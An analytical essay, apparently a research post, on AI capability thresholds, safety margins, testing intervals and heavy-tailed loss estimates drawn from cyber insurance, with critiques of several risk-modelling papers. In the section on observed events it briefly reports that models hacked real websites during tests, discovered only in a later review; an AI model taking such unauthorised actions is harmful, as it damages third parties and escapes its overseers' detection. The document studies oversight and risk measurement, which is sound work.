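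Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, went further on 6 November, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She based this on METR's separate assessment of progress up to October and the wording of the policy. The public index alone gives weaker support. If the error around METR's estimate of 1.9 is roughly Gaussian in logarithms, with an upper limit of 2.8, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40%. That calculation also assumes METR's baseline period is the right one. Cotra's case therefore depends partly on METR's overall judgment, which drew on redacted evidence.

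In early November, Anthropic's amended prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. A second amendment to the prospectus the next day said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, the system card and the second amendment can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

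A safety margin is meant to let a developer act on an expected doubling, since a trend measured on finished models describes research already done. But the policy does not specify how probable the doubling must be. In the regime-switching examples, a forecaster who acts at a probability of 10% would act well before one who waits for 90%, even with the same data. The filing also does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the decision.

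Estimates of the speed-up had been rising for weeks. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If estimates keep rising, a developer that waits until its central estimate passes 2 will usually act late.

### The cost of acting early

A wider margin triggers safeguards earlier. In the example with half-yearly tests, a margin of three standard deviations raises the alarm about ten months before the expected crossing if scores rise 14 points a year. A margin of 5.3 standard deviations raises it about three months earlier than that. Nearly all such alarms will look false at first. Under the Gaussian, a model exactly at the edge of the three-standard-deviation margin has a 99.87% chance of not crossing the threshold before the next test.

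Whether the extra three months are worthwhile depends on the harm from a breach compared with the burden of the safeguards. Under the Student-t distribution, the wider margin lowers the breach probability for that interval from 0.69% to 0.14%, so it is worthwhile only if a breach would be more than about 180 times as bad as three months of early safeguards. If trends can also break at a hazard of 0.25 a year, the probability falls from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the required ratio drops to about 25. For thresholds meant to prevent mass casualties, the harm from a breach could easily exceed either ratio, although the decision also depends on what level of harm is tolerable.

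How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the threshold triggers. Semafor describes Anthropic's earlier policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would have stopped training a model unless it was certain the model would be safe. A company in a commercial race has a strong incentive to keep a narrow margin before such a trigger. Since February 2026, crossing the research threshold has led to less drastic steps. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats, run ambitious security projects and seek outside review of its Risk Reports. It treats stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

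Milder responses to crossing a threshold make it practical to act early, but they protect less when the danger is real. Anthropic's policy suggests a compromise in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards. A developer could then use a wide safety margin for extra logging and a narrower one for delaying a release.

### Shorter intervals, monitoring and observed events

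Testing more often is the most direct protection against a break in the trend, as the table of intervals shows. If growth doubles and nobody corrects the trend, the chance of a breach with monthly tests is 1.3% each month, or about 8% over six months, compared with 95% for one half-yearly interval. Monthly tests also reveal the break sooner. The gap between the scores and the old trend line grows by about 1.2 points a month, so it passes three standard deviations after roughly four months.

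Frequent tests produce more false alarms, especially if measurement errors have heavy tails. Suppose a developer declares a break whenever a score is three standard deviations above the trend. Ten years of monthly tests would include at least one false alarm 15% of the time with Gaussian errors and 57% of the time with Student-t errors. Requiring the next month's score to confirm the first would reduce the Student-t figure to below 1% but would delay the declaration by a month. This works only if the errors are independent. If both tests shared a flaw, such as a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data, the second score would be inflated too and would wrongly confirm the first.

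Full evaluations are also expensive, and Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule suggests that testing more often can make the tests worse. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which makes test quality more important. A developer whose tests are becoming less precise has to raise σ even if progress remains smooth.

Continuous monitoring can use figures that developers already collect, such as pretraining loss or the amount of code their staff produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if code quality has not changed. Others at METR disagree. Even if the calculation is right, it measures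 an input to research, so the figure would be a reasonable trigger for an early test but a poor one for strict safeguards.

Staff surveys are another indicator that is easy to run, but their use has already drawn criticism. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR accepted that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the staff survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before full automation, and asked for more leading indicators.

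The choice of measure can matter as much as the frequency of testing. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the score rose from 50.3% to 62.8%. Model 2 would therefore have counted as a small step under a safety margin set in AECI points, but as a considerable advance under one based on the substitution test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

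Assessments can also be scheduled independently of product releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside four participating developers during a fixed one-month window. Such an assessment can cover internal models that outsiders would not learn about through a release. But like any assessment with a fixed window, it gives no warning of a capability jump shortly after the window closes.

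Triggers based on observed events avoid that gap and need no baseline or breakpoint. Anthropic's policy already has some, such as requiring a new analysis when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. But these triggers work only if someone notices the event. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three cases during tests, and the company found these cases only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Zinner reports that Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that it identified a past acceleration in its development only after it had happened.

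A surprisingly high score can trigger a full evaluation. If the developer sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the trend, the false-alarm rate per model is 2.3% with Gaussian errors and 2.0% with Student-t errors. With ten new models a year, either rate means one false alarm every four or five years. With a σ of 1.5 points, Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered an evaluation, because it scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line. At two standard deviations, the developer doesn't need to know the shape of the tail, and a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary evaluation.

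## Expected harm when losses are heavy-tailed

Capability thresholds describe what a system can do, but analysts also need to forecast the damage to judge how much crossing one would matter. They usually define risk as probability times loss, summed over everything that could go wrong. For recurring incidents, annual risk is the expected number of incidents per year times the average loss per incident. Analysts can estimate both numbers from past records, but the average is unreliable when a few incidents cause most of the damage.

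French cyber insurance shows how much a few large claims can affect total losses. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, cite a survey of policies sold through brokers, in which claims came to 167% of premiums. Without 4 of the 182 claims, the figure would have been 85%, and the business would have looked profitable. About 2% of the claims made up about half the cost.

### The mean of a Pareto loss

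If losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and exponent α, the average loss is

αm/(α − 1), for α above 1.

As α falls towards 1, the average loss grows without limit. The average is infinite when α is 1 or less (a tail index ξ of 1 or more), because the probability of large losses falls too slowly to offset their size. The table compares two values of α, both with a minimum loss of $1 million.

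| | α = 3 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.3 million | $1.9 million |
| Loss exceeded by 1 incident in 1,000 | $10 million | $534 million |
| Mean loss | $1.5 million | $11 million |
| Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of incidents | 4.6% | 66% |
| Share from the worst one in a million | 0.01% | 28% |

The typical incident is about the same size for α = 3 and α = 1.1. But a record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of including none from the worst 1% of the distribution. In that case, the record's expected average is 4% below the true mean for α = 3 and 65% below it for α = 1.1.

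If the mean is infinite, the average loss per incident never converges. For α = 0.7, ten times as many incidents typically produce about 27 times the total loss, so the average rises 2.7-fold. An analyst could easily mistake this rise for a trend towards more severe incidents, although the distribution has not changed.

### Estimates from cyber losses

Nobody has a long record of AI losses, and the nearest well-measured case is cyber risk. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the number of personal identities lost per incident followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, and that the exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. For financial losses from cyber incidents, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites two studies with exponents of 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as for nuclear power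 accidents.

Larger databases give similar results. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) studied three of them and found an infinite mean in most cases. The tail was getting heavier for malicious incidents and was stable or getting lighter for negligent ones. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found infinite means in most business sectors. The two results are not independent, because both rely on Advisen, a commercial database of publicly reported incidents.

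Other researchers have found finite means. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, fitted 60,985 damage figures from complaints to the French gendarmerie and estimated α at 1.24 (ξ = 0.81), which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. Hill's estimator, applied to the same data, gave a ξ of 0.96 with a published interval of 0.55 to 1.37, so an infinite mean remained possible. That interval looks wrong, because with about 2,000 damage figures above the threshold, the paper's formula implies a range of only 0.92 to 1.00. The narrower range would exclude the main estimate of 0.81 and just reach an infinite mean.

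There is also some disagreement about whether the tail is heavy. Eling and colleagues mention a study by Woods and colleagues in which the thin-tailed gamma distribution fitted better. A lognormal also describes the sizes of data breaches well. Its mean is always finite, and it is hard to distinguish from a Pareto in a modest sample.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each source records. The gendarmerie's complaints come from individuals and companies in rural and suburban areas, and probably include few of the largest corporations. One of the databases used by Eling and colleagues leaves out losses below $100,000. In Advisen, only 5,789 of 111,253 incidents had a known financial loss.

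The largest recorded losses are also the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, point out that losses of a billion dollars or more are often rounded, and that companies may never pay court awards in full. Excluding the largest losses improves an estimate only if those figures are false. When Peters and colleagues excluded them, the estimated mean loss in finance and administrative services changed from infinite to finite, and calculated premiums fell by up to 86% and 93%. In three other sectors, most estimates still implied very heavy tails, yet the largest falls in premiums were 99% or more.

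One table in the same paper exaggerates the tail by fitting a Pareto to every loss in a sector, however small. For information companies, the smallest recorded loss was $1, the median was about $38,000, and the fitted α was 0.09. A Pareto that starts at $1 needs a tiny exponent to reach that median, so the 0.09 describes the spread of ordinary losses and carries almost no information about extreme ones.

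These studies are fairly strong evidence that cyber losses have a heavy tail, probably with infinite variance. It remains unclear whether the mean is finite, and an estimate of expected harm depends on that.

### AI incidents, insurers and risk models

Public databases of AI incidents consist largely of news reports. They can show that a kind of harm has occurred, and they are a good source of scenarios, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because they don't count the uses that went well. They also seldom estimate what the harm cost, and the number of entries can rise only because journalists take more interest. Even if every entry included a cost, the estimates from cyber losses suggest that a few hundred entries would be too few to estimate the tail exponent precisely.

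*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses incident databases, litigation data and measures of use such as daily message rates. It contrasts a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits, and warns that losses could become heavy-tailed. The warning is reasonable, but larger record losses are weak evidence for it, because the largest loss tends to grow with use even if the distribution of loss sizes stays the same.

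For insurers, the tail exponent α determines whether pooling risks helps. If losses are independent, the chance that the average loss over n policies exceeds some very large amount is roughly n^(1 − α) times the chance for a single policy. For 100 policies, that factor is 1 in 10,000 when α is 3, about 0.6 when α is 1.1, and about 4 when α is 0.7, so in the last case pooling makes a very large average loss more likely. Peters and colleagues found this effect in a simulated portfolio covering five sectors. The portfolio's value at risk, the loss it would exceed with a given small probability, was 1.3 to 1.9 times the weighted average for the separate sectors.

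AI losses may not be independent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how one faulty model update, or one exploit that spreads between tools, could produce claims from many customers at once. No loss data exist for estimating how often that happens, so the paper proposes calibrating with similar events such as cloud outages. This is a sensible way to estimate the size of a shared failure, but a cloud outage usually ends when engineers restore the service, while a harmful action by an AI agent may be irreversible.

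Without data, modellers have to assume how heavy the tail is. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that adopt AI with and without insurance. Once a severity score passes 0.25, the simulation amplifies losses with a tail multiplier of 12, and a related term in the premium formula is 1 + 12 × 0.13 = 2.56. The experiments vary several other parameters but keep these two inputs fixed, so they cannot show how much the benefits of insurance depend on the tail.

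Quantitative models of AI misuse mostly use expected values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a scenario into steps, estimates each one, and compares the expected annual damage with a limit such as $1 billion. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), builds nine such models to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency and success rate of attacks, and the resulting harm.

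Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar structure to propose common thresholds for AI companies. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability of success and h the average harm per success. For public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate about $68 billion a year in additional harm from cyberattacks. They call their inputs illustrative, and the total scales with an estimate of global cybercrime losses whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

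The mean harm per attack, h, depends on the tail of the loss distribution. If the tail exponent α is 1.1, an estimate of h from a short record will usually be too low, and if α is 0.7, h has no finite value unless losses are capped. The methodology calls for running the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges, a step that Anterola and colleagues postpone. Those runs would show the uncertainty about h, but they would not by themselves make the distribution of harm from a single attack heavy-tailed.

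### What a cap on losses changes

Strictly speaking, every real mean is finite, because no loss can exceed the world's wealth and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes cutting off the tail, or replacing its far end with a thinner one, as common ways to avoid an infinite mean. But Chen and Wang argue that models with infinite means often fit the available data better, and that adding a cap can give varying or misleading results.

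If losses follow a Pareto but cannot exceed H, the mean is

m·[1 + ((H/m)^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α)], for α other than 1.

The next table again sets m at $1 million. The higher cap, $100 trillion, is roughly a year of world output.

| Exponent | Mean with a cap of $1 trillion | Mean with a cap of $100 trillion | Mean without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.1 | $8.5 million | $9.4 million | $11 million |
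| 0.7 | $208 million | $835 million | Infinite |

For α = 0.7, expected harm depends mainly on the cap, and past incidents provide almost no information about it. The average of past losses is still a poor guide. With the higher cap, there is a 73% chance that none of 1,000 incidents exceeds $100 billion. If none does, their expected average is about $71 million, less than a tenth of the true mean.

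An insurer can cap its own losses by limiting what a policy pays. Lopez and colleagues argue that the tail still matters, because the insurer has to know it to set the limit sensibly and because customers may not buy a policy that leaves out the losses they fear most. A limit also leaves the excess with the customer or the public, so it does not reduce the expected harm to society.

### The dismal theorem

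A forecast can have an infinite mean even when the losses themselves are thin-tailed, if nobody knows their scale. Suppose losses are exponential with an unknown mean, and n past losses add up to T. With a standard uninformative prior, the probability that the next loss exceeds x is

(T/(T + x))^n.

This is a Pareto-like tail with exponent n. After one catastrophe, the expected size of the next is infinite because we have too little data, and in this case a second observation makes it finite. After three, the expected size is T/2.

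The economist Martin Weitzman proved a stronger result, the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, and suppose one more unit of consumption is worth e^(−ηY), which is higher when people are poorer. If Y is Gaussian with a known variance, the expected worth of that unit is finite. If people have to estimate the variance from past data, their forecast of Y follows a Student-t distribution. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) then grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of |Y|, so the expectation is infinite for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, the theorem would justify giving up almost everything today to protect a little future consumption. Weitzman concluded more mildly that a cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe may depend mostly on what the analyst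 assumes about the tail.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should pay almost any price to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does in practice. The theorem also leaves out the possibility that people might learn about a danger and act in time.

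Nordhaus's objections to an infinite expected harm are convincing. They are less convincing against Weitzman's conclusion, because once the analyst caps the harm, the result can depend on the cap, as the capped mean does for α = 0.7. For AI, much depends on whether developers could still correct course, and they would have less time to do so if capability jumped between two tests.

### Point forecasts

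In a related dispute over COVID-19, Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that a single number is nearly useless for forecasting a quantity such as pandemic deaths. The average death toll of past pandemics converges too slowly, so a short record without a large pandemic is not reassuring. They thought decisions should be based on the tail, and that precautions against a multiplying threat should begin before anyone can forecast its size.

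In *Forecasting for COVID-19 Has Failed* (2020), John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner defended forecasting, with reservations. They attributed its failures to poor data, wrong assumptions and models too sensitive to small changes, and thought better practice could correct some of these. They also recommended forecasting whole distributions instead of single values, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Their strongest point is that precautions can also do extreme harm, so a policy based on the worst case for the disease should also consider the worst case for the lockdown.

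How far the argument applies to AI depends on the quantity being forecast. A benchmark score is bounded, and a point forecast of next year's score can be useful even if it is often somewhat wrong, but a point forecast of next year's mean damage is much less useful. Medians and other percentiles exist for every distribution, including a Pareto with α = 0.7, whose median is 2.7 times its minimum. A forecaster can therefore give the median loss and the probability of a loss above $1 billion without assuming that the mean is finite.

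### Catastrophe as a threshold crossing

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes deriving the tail from a mechanism. In this toy model, a control parameter c varies at random. It might stand for computing resources or the intensity of an attack. Below a critical value c* the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above c*, the system jumps to another state, and the loss depends on how far it moves. The main theorem states that for large losses

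P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c* + η(y)),

where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would then reduce to estimating the chance of crossing c*. This would be very useful, since developers might be able to monitor c before any harm occurred.

The theorem does not work as stated. If η(y) shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches the probability of crossing c*, which is positive. The probability of a loss above any figure, however large, would then be close to that value or higher, so infinite loss would have positive probability. With a Pareto tail, the probability of exceeding a figure falls to zero as the figure grows.

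Perrier's main example also violates the theorem's condition. The example uses a fold, a simple type of sudden transition, in which the new state's distance from zero grows as the square root of c − c*. If the loss is the square of that distance, the loss is proportional to c − c*, and η(y) grows with y. An exponential tail in c then gives an exponential tail in losses. A steeper loss function could make the tail heavier than exponential, but a power law would still have to come from the assumed distribution of c.

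Perrier mentions a variant that could create a heavy tail by itself. Suppose the loss is 1/(c − c*), which is greatest just past the threshold. The loss exceeds y when c is above c* by less than 1/y. If c has a smooth distribution, the probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/y, which is a power law with α = 1 and an infinite mean. Chen and Wang give a similar example, the reciprocal of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But in Perrier's variant, harm would decline as c moved further past the threshold, which is hard to justify if c measures computing resources.

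A weaker claim does hold. If serious harm requires crossing c*, the probability of that harm cannot exceed the probability of crossing c*, whatever the shape of the tail. To use that bound, developers would have to identify c and c* in a real system, and Perrier's paper contains no data on either.

### Limits on probability at each severity

Very different risks can have the same expected loss. Suppose one AI system causes 10,000 incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, and another has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Both have an expected annual loss of $1 billion. California's SB 53 concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so only the second system poses the kind of risk it addresses. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch when they compare their annual total with the law's $1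 billion threshold. About 73% of their total comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks, most of them individually small.

Safety regulators in other fields often set stricter limits on the probability of more severe accidents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline for hazardous installations allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and those with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10. A Pareto tail with α below 2 falls more slowly than the Dutch limit, so it eventually exceeds that limit unless something caps the losses. Making ordinary incidents rarer only raises the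 number of deaths at which this happens.

SB 53 specifies a severity but no numerical probability. Adding a probability would still require estimating the tail, but would make the estimate less fragile. Suppose AI incidents costing more than $100 million occur once a year. The annual chance of one above $100 billion is then about 1 in 2,000 if the tail exponent α is 1.1 and 1 in 126 if it is 0.7. This 16-fold range is wide, but a regulator can set a limit that allows for it. Expected loss, however, is finite if α is 1.1 and infinite if α is 0.7, unless the regulator also chooses a cap on losses.

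Probability limits have their own weakness, because a system could satisfy all of them while causing many small losses. Regulators could address both problems by limiting the expected loss from incidents below a stated size, where there are enough records to estimate it, and limiting the probability of larger incidents.
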